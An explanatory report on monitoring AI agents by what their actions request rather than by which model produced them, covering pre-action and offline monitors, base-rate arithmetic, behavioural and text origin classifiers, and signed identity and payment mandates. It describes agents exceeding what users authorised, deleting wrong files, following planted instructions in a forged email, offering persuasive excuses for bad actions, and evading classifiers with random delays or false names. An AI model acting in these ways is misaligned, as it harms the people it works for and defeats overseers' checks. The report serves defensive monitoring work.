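# Monitoring AI agents by what they request rather than by which model is acting

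## What a monitor of AI agents sees, and what it can ask

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions through software tools, such as paying a bill, sending an email, deleting a file or publishing a page. Monitoring agents means examining those actions, before or after they happen, to stop the harmful ones or at least notice them. A monitor can check where an action came from, for example which company's model produced it, or whether a person did. It can also check what the action requests, whom it affects and how someone has presented it. These two kinds of check need different data and fail in different ways.

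### Agents, harnesses and actions

A language model on its own produces only text. The software around it, known as the harness, gives the model its tools and turns some of that text into actions. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes a cycle in which the agent receives a prompt, calls the model, executes an action, observes the result and starts again. Engineers have not settled on one definition of the harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, counts everything except the model as part of the harness, including safety controls. For example, Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, is the harness and Claude is the model inside it, according to product documentation cited in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026). A model can run in many harnesses, which can often run other models too.

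Below, an action means a single tool call, such as a payment, an email, a click, or a shell command (a typed instruction to a computer's operating system).

*When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*, by the law firm Ashfords, describes a hypothetical standing instruction to pay every supplier invoice that matches an approved purchase order. Suppose a company's purchasing agent has a similar instruction, and an employee asks it to pay a supplier's invoice for £4,800. In the company's mailbox, the agent reads an email, apparently from the supplier, with new bank details. Its next action is a payment of £4,800 to the new account. The supplier may really have changed banks, or a criminal may have written the email.

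Criminals ran this fraud long before agents existed. The banking trade body UK Finance calls it an invoice or mandate scam in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026*. The victim means to pay a legitimate payee, but a criminal persuades them to send the money elsewhere, often after breaking into an email account. British banks and payment firms confirmed 2,305 such cases in 2025, with losses of £41.3 million. The average loss was about £18,000, so £4,800 would not stand out by its size. Business accounts bore 68% of the losses. Businesses often make large genuine payments, which makes a fraudulent one harder to spot.

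### Before the action or after it

A monitor is a system that examines actions and allows, questions, blocks or reports them. It raises an alert when it passes an action or a case on for a second look.

Some monitors check an action before it runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one in which a second AI model judges shell commands, web requests and other risky tool calls, and the harness executes only those that pass. File reads and edits inside the user's own project are exempt. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, several of the company's subscription plans now start in this mode.

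Other monitors read the record of an agent's actions afterwards. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes how AI companies watch the agents that do their internal work. Separate models review transcripts of finished actions and flag suspicious ones, which human reviewers then judge. The delay can be short; OpenAI, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces concerning activity.

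Thirty minutes is too long for the invoice. A British bank transfer usually arrives within seconds, and after that the company can recover the money only if it gets a refund or the receiving bank still has the funds. UK Finance reports that victims of invoice and mandate scams got back 48% of their losses in 2025. Later review does let the reviewer see the whole sequence of actions and use more computation, and it doesn't delay anyone's work. That makes it suitable for a deleted test file, but a monitor should check a payment to an unfamiliar account before the money is sent.

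### Who monitors, and with what information

At least three parties can monitor the purchasing agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls them the developer, the deployer and the service provider. The developer builds the AI system, which includes training the model. The deployer operates the system and serves it to users. The service provider runs an outside service that the agent deals with, such as a booking site or a bank. One company can hold more than one of these roles. Chan and colleagues note that the deployer generally has access to all of the agent's outputs, while a service provider knows only what concerns its own service.

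A developer can monitor a model most closely when it runs the model on its own computers. In OpenAI's system, detectors first inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly, every word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the tool actions, whatever reasoning is available and the full sequence of events. OpenAI built this system for its own training runs and internal use. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes extending misalignment monitoring to all outside use of that model with tools. A developer that releases a model for others to run on their own machines cannot see this activity.

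The deployer here is the firm that sells or operates the purchasing software. If it rents the model from a developer, it cannot see the model's internal activity. But it has the employee's instruction, the purchase order, the email and the payment call, provided it keeps them. Chan and colleagues point out that some deployers choose not to keep such records, out of respect for users' privacy.

A website gets much less. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, studied what a site can learn by adding a small script to its pages. The script recorded clicks, scrolls, key presses and page changes, with times to the millisecond. It had no access to the text the model generated or to anything inside the model. (A site also receives network addresses and browser details, which the study left out on purpose.)

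The bank receives a payment order with an amount, a payee's name, an account number and a time. It can compare these with the customer's past payments and check whether the name matches the account, which British banks call confirmation of payee. It may also have information from other banks about the destination account. It doesn't have the email or the employee's instruction. Payments lawyers at Freshfields (2026) are worried about this gap, and write that payment firms must work out how to verify an agent and whether they can ensure that its payments are consistent with what the payer asked for.

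So the evidence on the £4,800 is split between the deployer and the bank. The deployer has the email that explains the change of account, and the bank is far better placed to know whether that account has a bad history.

A monitor can do worse with more information. Anthropic's pre-action check reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The company removes the agent's explanations and the results its tools return, because an agent can produce a persuasive excuse for a bad action, and a web page or file can contain text written to mislead whoever reads it. When Anthropic restored the explanations and tool results, the check did worse on its test set of overeager actions, in which an agent goes beyond what the user authorised.

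### Four things "source" can mean

People who ask for the source of an agent's action may want any of four facts, and the invoice case includes all four.

People monitoring AI agents may want to know which model acted. Lugoloobi and colleagues try to answer this question for a browsing session, assuming that the site has already determined whether the visitor is an AI or a human. Websites have long tried to make that distinction to keep out automated traffic. An origin classifier is a system that infers the answer to either question from behaviour or text.

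When an AI agent makes a payment for a company, the people monitoring it may want to know who authorised the payment. This is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose authority it acts, in this case the purchasing company. Banks already have to establish something close to this. Freshfields explains that under British and EU rules, a customer who starts an electronic payment must generally prove their identity with two independent elements, drawn from something they know, something they possess and something they are. The usual methods are designed for a human with a PIN or a fingerprint. Ashfords reports that the British government, in a July 2026 consultation, asks whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability need to change for payments by agents. One technical answer is a signed identity, a cryptographic statement by an agent's operator of who they are.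 Others can verify the statement, so they don't have to guess who operates the agent from its behaviour.

The last thing to check is where the data in the action came from. The account number in the payment came from an email. The same payment to the same account would look quite different if the number had come from the company's own supplier records. Anthropic acknowledges that its check is weak on this point. For example, if an agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the check cannot determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. If the same check were applied to the invoice, it would have access to the employee's request and the payment but not the email.

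The dispute is about how useful it is to know which model acted, or whether the actor was an AI at all. A monitor that concentrates on requests still has good reason to use authorisation and the origin of the data. It mainly uses request features, which are measurable facts about what is requested, whom or what the action targets, and how the request is framed, including its urgency, secrecy, claimed authority and stated justification. UK Finance's description of "CEO fraud" includes several of these features, as a criminal poses as the chief executive and asks the finance team for an urgent payment to a new account.

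Knowing which model is acting may not help a monitor much. The same model in the same harness could pay the right account on Monday and the wrong one on Tuesday because of an email, and a tired clerk could make the same mistake. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: overeagerness, an honest mistake, instructions planted by an outsider, and a goal of the model's own. In all four cases, its defence is to block the action.

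But models do differ. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists planted instructions significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A forged email about bank details is similar to a planted instruction, so knowing which of the two models is paying the invoice helps in estimating the risk. Working out how much it helps takes some arithmetic.

### How much a signal is worth

Payment fraud is rare. *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor* (Delesalle and Davey, 2026) puts it at about 1 in 2,500 payments across the British industry in 2025. The figure was about 1 in 6,000 for payments that customers start through Open Banking, which lets authorised outside firms initiate payments from a customer's account. The rate for payments made by agents may be higher or lower than either of these. The table shows a hypothetical monitor applied to a million payments, with fraud at the industry rate.

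| | Monitor flags | Monitor lets through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Harmless | 9,996 | 989,604 | 999,600 |
| Total | 10,316 | 989,684 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful, here 400 in a million, or 0.04%. Recall is the share of harmful actions the monitor flags, here 320 out of 400, or 80%. Some sources instead give the false negative rate, which is the share of harmful actions the monitor misses, here 20%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions the monitor flags, here 1%. Precision is the share of flagged actions that are harmful, here 320 out of 10,316, or about 3%.

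Readers often confuse the last two. In this table, 97% of the alerts are wrong, although a false positive rate of 1% sounds as though nearly all of them would be right. Even a decent monitor can produce this result, because harmless payments outnumber frauds so heavily that 1% of the harmless payments is far more than 80% of the frauds. Somebody has to pay for checking all these alerts.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, expresses this compactly when one writes it in odds:

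odds of harm after a signal = odds of harm before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a signal is among harmful actions than among harmless ones. The monitor flags 80% of harmful payments and 1% of harmless ones, so a flag has a ratio of 80. Before the flag, the odds of fraud are 400 to 999,600, or 1 to 2,499. Multiplying by 80 gives odds of 80 to 2,499 after the flag, or about 1 to 31, which matches the 3% precision. The table contains the same calculation, since 320 is 400 × 0.8 and 9,996 is 999,600 × 0.01. If only 1 payment in 6,000 were fraudulent, the odds after a flag from the same monitor would fall to about 1 to 75.

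A signal with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however accurately it is measured, and the same test applies to a model's identity. Suppose that one model makes 20% of the harmless payments and 40% of the fraudulent ones (the figures are invented). Its name then has a ratio of 2, so a perfect origin classifier would move the odds of fraud from 1 to 2,499 to about 1 to 1,250, which is still too low for any bank to stop a payment. Now suppose that criminals have found a way to hijack an obscure model, which makes 0.1% of the harmless payments and 30% of the fraudulent ones. Its name has a ratio of 300, which raises the odds to about 1 to 8 and makes the name well worth knowing. The value of knowing a model's identity therefore depends on how far harm is concentrated in particular models, which a classifier's accuracy does not measure.

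A monitor can also combine signals. A second signal with a ratio of 80 would take the odds from 1 to 31 up to about 2.6 to 1, but only if the two signals are independent among harmful actions and among harmless ones. If emails that give new bank details usually sound urgent too, the urgency adds little evidence once the monitor has detected the new details.

### The nearest older practice

Banks have worked under these odds for decades in two different jobs, stopping fraud and detecting money laundering. A fraud system scores a payment in the seconds before the money leaves, and the bank lets it through, holds it or asks the customer to confirm. The bank later learns roughly how well it did, because victims complain. The purchasing company, for example, will hear from its real supplier when the £4,800 does not arrive. These reports are slow and incomplete. UK Finance counts a case only once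 a firm has confirmed it and money has gone, and victims of investment or romance scams sometimes take years to realise what happened. Monitoring for money laundering, the disguising of criminal proceeds, mostly examines payments that have already gone through. Software picks out suspicious patterns over days or months, investigators at the bank review them, and the bank reports what it still suspects to the authorities, in Britain the National Crime Agency. Nobody in a laundering scheme complains, and the bank seldom learns whether its suspicion was right. It can count its alerts and reports, but it cannot say with any confidence what share of the laundering it caught.

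A supervisor of AI agents faces much the same conditions as a bank screening payments: a great many actions, very few of them harmful, opponents who adapt, and no direct view of anyone's intentions. Bank fraud also illustrates both sides of the debate over whether to check who is acting or what they request. According to UK Finance, criminals took £703.4 million in 2025 through payments that the account holder never authorised, where the bank needs to check who is really giving the order. They took another £576.4 million through payments that the account holder did authorise, after being deceived. A perfect identity check would have passed all of these. The comparison with AI agents is weakest in the variety of actions to check, because a payment order has a few fixed fields, whereas a shell command can do almost anything to a computer.

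## Identifying which model produced an action

A company that runs a purchasing agent can look up which model it rents. A website or bank that receives the agent's requests usually can't, so it has to infer the model from the agent's behaviour. Researchers can now do this very accurately under controlled conditions, but accuracy drops when the conditions change. Even a perfect classifier might not help a monitor much in detecting harm.

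### Building an origin classifier

Lugoloobi and colleagues first gave 14 models the same 1,050 tasks, which involved answering questions on Wikipedia and shopping on Amazon. There were two sets of tasks for each site. Every model controlled the browser through the same harness, Midscene.js, and saw only screenshots, so that any differences would come from the model. The tracking script described earlier recorded what each agent did on the page.

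The researchers then turned each recording into 41 numbers, or features. Some describe timing, such as the delay before the first action, the average gap between events, and whether the agent slowed down in the second half of the session. Others describe the actions, such as how far down the page the agent scrolled, how widely its clicks were scattered, and what share of them landed on links.

Five kinds of classifier were trained on recordings from half of the tasks, each recording labeled with the name of the model that produced it. XGBoost performed best. It builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors in the earlier ones. Given the features of a new session, it outputs the most probable of the 14 models.

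The usual score for such a classifier is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. Here, precision and recall measure how well the classifier identifies the model, not how well it detects harm. For Claude Opus 4.6, recall is the share of its sessions that the classifier labels correctly, and precision is the share of sessions labelled Opus 4.6 that came from it. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all the models.

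The paper's headline figure of 96% is the F1 for a single model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of Wikipedia questions. Across all 14 models, XGBoost's macro-F1 was between 0.73 and 0.79, depending on the task set. Guessing would give about 0.07. The lowest score for any model was 0.45.

The classifier got most of its information from timing. The models differed in how long they paused before acting, how much those pauses varied, and whether clicks took longer than other actions.

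### When the conditions change

Agents that visit a real website run in many different harnesses. Lugoloobi and colleagues therefore ran six of the models in a second harness, Browser Use, which gives the model the page's text as well as screenshots. Classifiers trained and tested on the same harness scored about 0.80 to 0.83. Those trained on one harness and tested on the other scored between 0.10 and 0.21, where guessing among six models would score 0.17. Training on recordings from both harnesses raised the score to between 0.74 and 0.81. The classifiers had evidently learned how a model behaves in a particular harness, so a site needs labelled recordings of each combination of model and harness it wants to recognise.

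Changing the website lowered scores similarly. A classifier trained on Wikipedia sessions scored 0.30 on Amazon, and one trained on Amazon scored 0.26 on Wikipedia. Classifiers also do worse when there are more candidate models. On one set of Wikipedia questions, macro-F1 fell from 0.97 with two candidates to 0.78 with fourteen.

The classifier also needs many events to identify a model reliably. Averaged over the four task sets, macro-F1 was 0.27 after 10 events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. If the purchasing agent pays the invoice through the bank's website, typing the amount and account details takes perhaps 30 key presses, and macro-F1 after 30 events was only 0.41. If it pays through a direct software connection, the bank sees no clicks or key presses.

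A site will eventually encounter a model that its classifier wasn't trained on. To test this case, Lugoloobi and colleagues left one model at a time out of training and checked whether the classifier could detect that it was unfamiliar. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that the classifier rates a random session from the left-out model as more unfamiliar than a random session from a known model. Random guessing gives 0.5. Most results were above 0.60, and the best was 0.84, for GPT-5.4. Seed-2.0-Lite, which had been very easy to identify, scored 0.38 on one of the shopping sets, meaning the classifier tended to mistake it for a known model.

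Agents can also change their habits, by accident or on purpose. Random delays between actions sharply reduced the scores of a classifier trained on sessions without delays, but it largely recovered after retraining on delayed sessions. In a separate test with four models, instructing the agents to follow a standard browsing procedure cut macro-F1 from 0.92 to 0.44. Retraining on sessions that followed the procedure raised it to 0.96.

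Fitting the classifier takes about three seconds, but collecting the recordings for all four task sets took about three days and cost $2,890 in model fees. A site would have to repeat some of this work regularly, because *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents' behavioural profiles, though specific to a model, shift from one generation of models to the next.

A service can identify the model much more reliably by asking the agent questions. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) replaces the usual test for keeping out bots with a short multiple-choice quiz whose questions have no right answer. For example, when asked 20 times to pick a colour of the rainbow, GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude-Sonnet-5 chose blue every time, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.7-Flash always chose red. Ten such questions identified the right model out of 25 with 99.0% accuracy. With 30 answers,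 accuracy was 99.7% across 28 pairings of agent software and model.

That result covers only models whose preferences the service has already recorded. It still weakens the simplest objection to monitoring by origin, that the classifiers are unreliable, because they can be reliable for known models.

Yan et al. and Lugoloobi et al. both treat identification mainly as a danger to the agent's user. A hostile site that knows which model is visiting can choose the attack most likely to work on that model.

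### Telling agents from people

For many sites, it would be enough to know whether a visitor is an AI. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared 56 undergraduates with seven agent products, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. The agents and students each booked a flight, shopped and wrote a forum post on a website built for the study. Each product supplied 1,000 recordings, split equally among the three tasks, and the students supplied 546 in total.

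Wang and colleagues computed 418 features of the browser, such as screen size and installed fonts, and 50 features of behaviour. With the browser features alone, the classifier's F1 was 0.82, partly because three of the products sometimes ran in browsers that looked identical. The classifier scored 0.9994 with the behavioural features alone and made no errors with both sets. The behavioural features worked well because a student's mouse travels across the page, while an agent's pointer jumps straight to where it clicks. The students also typed more slowly and far less evenly than the agents.

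These scores are for tasks the classifier had seen in training. When Wang and colleagues held back one of the three tasks for testing, F1 fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 with behavioural features alone, but was 0.93 to 0.97 with the combined set. The classifier has no category for products outside the seven in the study, and the human participants were undergraduates, who aren't typical of people online. Each product also has its own harness, so the study shows that products can be told apart, but not that the models inside them can.

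Wang and colleagues also turned on the AI-blocking controls in the free plan of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites. Cloudflare fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself. *FP-Agent* detected all seven. The comparison somewhat favors *FP-Agent*, which had trained on the same products on the same website, but it suggests that site owners who relied on the free controls were missing most agents. Cloudflare has since launched a system that examines cursor movements throughout a session.

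Other controlled tests have given similar results. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (*Whose Agent Are You?*, 2026) used network data as well as behaviour to separate six agent types from people and older crawlers with 100% accuracy. After only three requests, the F1 score was just above 60%. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, 2026) could also distinguish all six agents they tested from people and from one another. Some of those agents got past every anti-bot defence in the test, and features meant to hide them often made them easier to detect.

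A site's ability to detect AI agents depends heavily on the categories it starts with. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) reports that classifiers with only the categories "human" and "bot" misclassified 30% to 39% of AI agents as human.

Akamai, a web security company, trained a classifier to tell agents from people using short sequences of mouse events, which it treated rather like words in a sentence. Agent sessions are sparse and direct, often with gaps of two to three seconds while the agent works out its next step. Akamai found that the people wrongly flagged as agents tended to be those who opened a page, clicked one link and left. It expects richer training to reduce these errors. For now, a clerk who opens an invoice, clicks "approve" and closes the page might look like an agent.

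Sometimes a session has more than one actor to identify. Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, report from Cloudflare's traffic that sessions often shift from human to agent and back, as when a shopper browses and then hands the checkout to an assistant. They want site owners to judge what a visitor is doing and why. Akamai likewise holds that sorting bots into good and bad is no longer enough and that products must detect intent. Both companies sell such products, so they have an interest in this advice, but mixed sessions do make it hard to give a visitor one label.

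### Detecting AI-written text

The same question comes up about text. Did a person or an AI write the email that gave the purchasing agent new bank details?

Detectors have become very good at handling long, unedited text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose models who had written a document. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, each detected 97% of fully AI-written documents. Out of 9,687 English documents written by people, Carbon wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. The documents in the collection averaged 751 words.

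False positive rates are harder to measure on text from outside the benchmarks. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), detectors set to flag 1% of human benchmark text flagged a larger share of control collections of web pages. The method overstates the false positive rate, though, because it counts every flag in those collections as an error. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) has a cleaner test, because it includes essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT's release. Pangram and a rival detector, GPTZero, almost never labelled these "AI". But counting "mixed" labels as well, and accepting less confident verdicts, raised GPTZero's false positive rate about tenfold, so a low published rate applies only to the label and threshold used to measure it.

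An email about bank details may be well under 100 words long. The detectors in *SnapJudge* (2026) still caught 88% of AI-written prose passages of that length, at a threshold that flags 0.1% of human passages. Pangram 4's detection rate depended much more on length.

Edited text is the hardest case, and studies seem to disagree about how often detectors catch it. In *SnapJudge*, six detectors caught between 0.6% and 6% of passages in which an AI had polished a tenth of the sentences. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of lightly AI-edited abstracts, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. Different thresholds probably explain part of the gap, since *SnapJudge* allowed almost no false positives, and "light" editing can mean different amounts of change. Whether it is correct to call a text AI-written when a person wrote it and an AI polished it also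 depends on the definition used. Desai and colleagues left Pangram's results on such documents out of their comparison for this reason.

Human editing can also affect detectors' results. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compares 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing. False positive rates differed widely between detectors on the same texts, and editing raised some detectors' scores while lowering others'. Software that rewords AI text can make it almost undetectable. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, fewer than 4% of AI-rewritten abstracts remained detectable after rewording.

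It is often possible to tell which company's model wrote a text, but usually not which version. Desai and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for only 35% of texts from eight other companies' models. It named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, usually giving an older model from the same company. Yan and colleagues did far better because they had recorded each candidate's preferences in advance, whereas Desai and colleagues gave their models no candidates or samples.

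Even a detector that was always right about the email's author would not tell the company with the invoice who owned the bank account, since an honest bookkeeper may well have asked an AI to tidy up the email and a criminal may have written it by hand.

### What a perfect classifier would add

Suppose, then, that a monitor always knows which model is acting, and that 1 action in 10,000 is harmful. Once the monitor learns the model's name, the chance that the action is harmful is simply that model's own rate of harm:

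chance of harm, given the model = base rate × (model's share of harmful actions ÷ model's share of all actions)

If a model produces the same share of harmful actions as of harmless ones, identifying it gives a likelihood ratio of 1, and the chance that the action is harmful stays at 1 in 10,000.

Suppose one model is responsible for half of all harmful actions. The table shows how much knowing that this model took an action would help in judging whether the action is harmful, depending on the model's share of harmless actions. The shares are invented.

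| Share of harmful actions | Share of harmless actions | Likelihood ratio | Chance that one of its actions is harmful |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 0.01% |
| 50% | 1% | 50 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 500 | 4.8% |
| 50% | 0.005% | 10,000 | 50% |

With a ratio of 50, about 199 out of every 200 of the model's actions are still harmless. A million actions would include 100 harmful ones, and this model would carry out 50 of those along with 9,999 harmless ones. A monitor that blocked the model completely would stop all 10,049 of its actions but miss the other 50 harmful ones, which came from models with better records.

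The base rate also limits the share of a widely used model's actions that can be harmful. A model that performs 1% of all actions performs 10,000 in a million, so even if it were responsible for all 100 harmful actions, only 1% of its actions would be harmful. For a model that performs 20% of all actions, the maximum is 0.05%. The name of a widely used model therefore cannot be strong evidence by itself that an action is harmful, however accurate the classifier is.

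A real classifier provides weaker evidence than perfect identification. Suppose it recognises the model with the terrible record 90% of the time but also attributes 5% of other models' actions to it. Of the million actions, it would attribute about 47 harmful and 58,500 harmless ones to that model. The likelihood ratio falls from 50 to about 8, and the chance that an action attributed to the model is harmful falls from 0.5% to 0.08%. Most of this drop comes from the misattributed 5%, because the other models act much more often.

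The best reply is that a monitor can combine the model's name with other signals. In the earlier payment example, the monitor's flag had a likelihood ratio of 80, so at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a flagged action has a 0.8% chance of being harmful. If the action also comes from a model with a likelihood ratio of 50, and the two signals are independent, the chance rises to 29%. A monitor that ignored the name would therefore lose useful information.

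The disagreement depends on whether harm is that concentrated. The fingerprinting studies by Lugoloobi and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Yan and colleagues can't settle this, because all three groups gave their agents ordinary tasks and measured only identification. Models differ in how well they resist planted instructions. But if one model gives in ten times as often as the average, and all harm comes from planted instructions, its rate of harmful actions is about 10 times the average, or 1 in 1,000. A ratio in the hundreds would require a more unusual case, like the hijacked obscure model in the earlier example, and criminals can always switch to a common model.

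The deployer is best placed to act on a model's weakness, by choosing another model or checking this one more strictly, and it already knows which model it runs. A bank handling an agent's payment would have to infer which model was acting, and would still have to check the payment even if it knew.

### Where the origin matters

These calculations concern only whether an action is harmful. Overseers have other questions, and to answer some of them they need to know which model produced the action.

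A provider that has banned a customer for fraud wants to keep that person out, even if their next request looks innocent. The model's name doesn't help much, because thousands of other customers use the same model, so the provider needs account records or a signed identity. A fingerprint of the model and harness together could still suggest that a new account belongs to a banned customer, which an investigator could then check. Sites can also hold operators accountable more easily when the operators identify themselves. According to Lee and Elmore, Cloudflare removes the "verified" label from bots that abuse the trust the label brought them.

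Some sites have rules about automation itself. Kang and colleagues considered agents that copy protected content without permission. A publisher that forbids automated copying needs to know whether a visitor is automated, and the visitor's requests may be the same as a keen reader's.

A company may also need to check that a model is what its supplier claims, because it could pay for one model and receive a cheaper or altered one. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) addresses this check for coding agents and warns that evidence of a model's family does not prove its version. It also cites work showing that a provider can tune a weaker model to imitate another's fingerprint. An altered copy is even harder to detect, since a small malicious change would probably leave most of the model's behavior intact. A mismatch is good reason to investigate, but the model may not be genuine even if its fingerprint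 matches. Cryptographic records of the service offer another kind of evidence.

Developers also want to know whether a rival has trained a model on their own model's outputs, a practice known as distillation. Fingerprints can help because habits seem to pass from the original to the copy. In *Agent trajectories as programs*, Oderinwale (2026) identified ten coding agents from the steps they took with 85.7% accuracy, against about 11% by chance. One of the ten had trained on the outputs of Claude 3.7, and its behaviour was about twice as close to Claude 3.7's as other pairs of models were to each other. Desai and colleagues found a similar resemblance in text. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly recognised most texts by two earlier models from the Chinese company Moonshot, but it attributed nearly all texts by their successor, Kimi K3, to Claude. This fits Anthropic's public reports of distillation,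 but it also means that a copied style can cause a monitor to identify the wrong model.

In a more routine case, a developer discovers that one release of its model sometimes deletes the wrong files. Every deployer then needs a list of that release's actions so that someone can check them and repair any damage. Inferring the version would be a poor way to compile the list, because Claude Fable 5.2 could rarely name a recent version from the text it produced. The harness can instead record the exact version with each action, and deployers have good reason to insist on this before anything goes wrong.

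Origin classifiers look strongest in investigations after an incident. Investigators already know that the actions were harmful, so the base rate of 1 in 10,000 no longer matters. They want to know which of a limited number of tools the attacker used. If each of 15 candidates starts with a 1 in 15 chance, a classifier that is right nine times out of ten narrows the search considerably.

In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could identify attacking agents by using decoy services that attract them and record what they do. They picked the right model out of 15 in at least 90% of cases, and the right harness out of four in 92%. Agents instructed to hide their identity gave false names, but their writing style still helped to identify them. Pasquini and colleagues argue that such results would let defenders track the same tools across attacks and test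 their defences against software that attackers use. Investigators now often depend on luck. In one campaign, the security team Unit 42 learned that the attacker was using a DeepSeek model and a harness called Hermes Agent only because the attacker had left session logs and configuration files exposed.

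## Signed identity and proof of authorisation

An agent's operator can have the agent prove who vouches for it, so that websites and banks don't have to guess. Payment companies are extending this so that an agent can also prove what its principal allowed it to do. Proof of identity helps a site recognise the same agent across visits, but reveals little about whether a particular request is harmful. Proof of authorisation is more useful for judging that, because a bank or shop can compare the request with what the principal allowed.

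### How an agent signs a web request

Websites have usually recognised well-behaved bots by their network addresses or by the name a bot gives in each request. Anyone can copy a name, and an address rented from a cloud company may recently have belonged to someone else. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is drafting a replacement called Web Bot Auth. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google, sets out the current draft.

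The operator creates a pair of keys, which are two long, mathematically related numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address. For each request, the agent's software uses the private key to compute a signature over certain parts of the request. The website looks up the public key and uses it to check the signature. Only someone with the private key can produce a signature that passes, and the check fails if anyone alters a signed part in transit.

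A signed request carries three additional headers, which are lines of data sent with it. One contains the signature. Another lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, when it was made, when it expires, and which key goes with it. The third gives the web address of the public key. The site treats this address as the agent's identity and can log, limit or block it. The operator can change its keys without changing the agent's identity, because the address stays the same.

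The signature must cover at least the name of the site and the address of the key. If it covers nothing else, anyone who intercepts it can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry limit of 24 hours. Agents can also sign the exact page they want, which considerably narrows the range of requests an intercepted signature can be used for.

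For payments, the more serious gap is the request body, where a web form usually puts details such as the amount and account number. The signature covers the body only if the agent adds a digest, a short code computed from the contents. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages. A bank should require the digest, because without it a valid signature would not show that the agent had sent that account number.

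Even a signature over the whole request proves only that someone holding a key published at a certain address signed the message. If the address is on a well-known company's domain, that company controls what appears there and so vouches for the key. Meunier and Major warn that a valid signature does not establish that an agent is benign or that anyone authorised its request. The signature doesn't identify the model either, because an operator can switch models and keep the same key.

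### Approval by a card network

A merchant can learn almost nothing about an agent from an unfamiliar web address, so card networks offer to vouch for agents. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes how a merchant can recognise agents that Visa has approved. The protocol uses the same signature standard as Web Bot Auth. According to VentureBeat, Visa vets an agent for trust and reliability before it receives a signing key. The agent's requests then indicate whether it intends to view or buy a product, and can carry data that helps the merchant recognise the customer and take payment.

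Visa's *Security and Trust* also describes replacing the customer's card number with a token that only an authorised agent can use. This should make a stolen token much less valuable than a stolen card number.

Mastercard supports Web Bot Auth in its Agent Pay service through a partnership with Cloudflare. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that both networks are also working with the payments company Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol.

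Visa tells merchants that checking the signature ensures that a request comes from a trustworthy source. That is true only if the agent was vetted well, and vetting happens before the agent starts work. If a forged email later misleads an approved agent, the agent still signs with the same key, so its requests still pass the check.

### What a mandate records

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google developed, handles authorisation mainly through mandates, which are signed records of what a user has allowed an agent to do. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a potential attacker, so nobody has to rely on the agent's account of what the user wanted.

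AP2 splits the record into two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the credential provider, the firm that supplies the payment details.

AP2's documentation gives an example in which an agent buys a user a pair of limited-edition gold trainers while the user is not present. The table shows the limits on the purchase. The item, merchant and expiry come from the documentation. The price limit is invented, but a payment mandate can contain one.

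| Limit | What the user allows | Who compares it with the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Item | One pair, identified by product code | Merchant |
| Merchant | One named shop | Merchant |
| Price | No more than $200 | Credential provider and, where relevant, the card network |
| Expiry | One hour after signing | Each company that receives a mandate |

The agent drafts these limits. A separate screen then displays them to the user, who approves them, for example with a fingerprint. No language model may run this screen, because it has to show the user exactly what they are signing. The signed mandate also includes the agent's public key, so another agent can't use the mandate.

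The user can now leave. When the agent finds the trainers, the merchant draws up and signs a checkout listing the item and its price, $199. The agent then signs a final mandate containing a code computed from that checkout, so nobody can later substitute a different checkout. The companies compare the purchase with the user's limits and refuse it if any comparison fails. AP2 requires ordinary program code for these comparisons, even at a company that uses an AI model to deal with the agent. A merchant has an interest in approving its own sale, but the mandate remains as evidence if the user complains.

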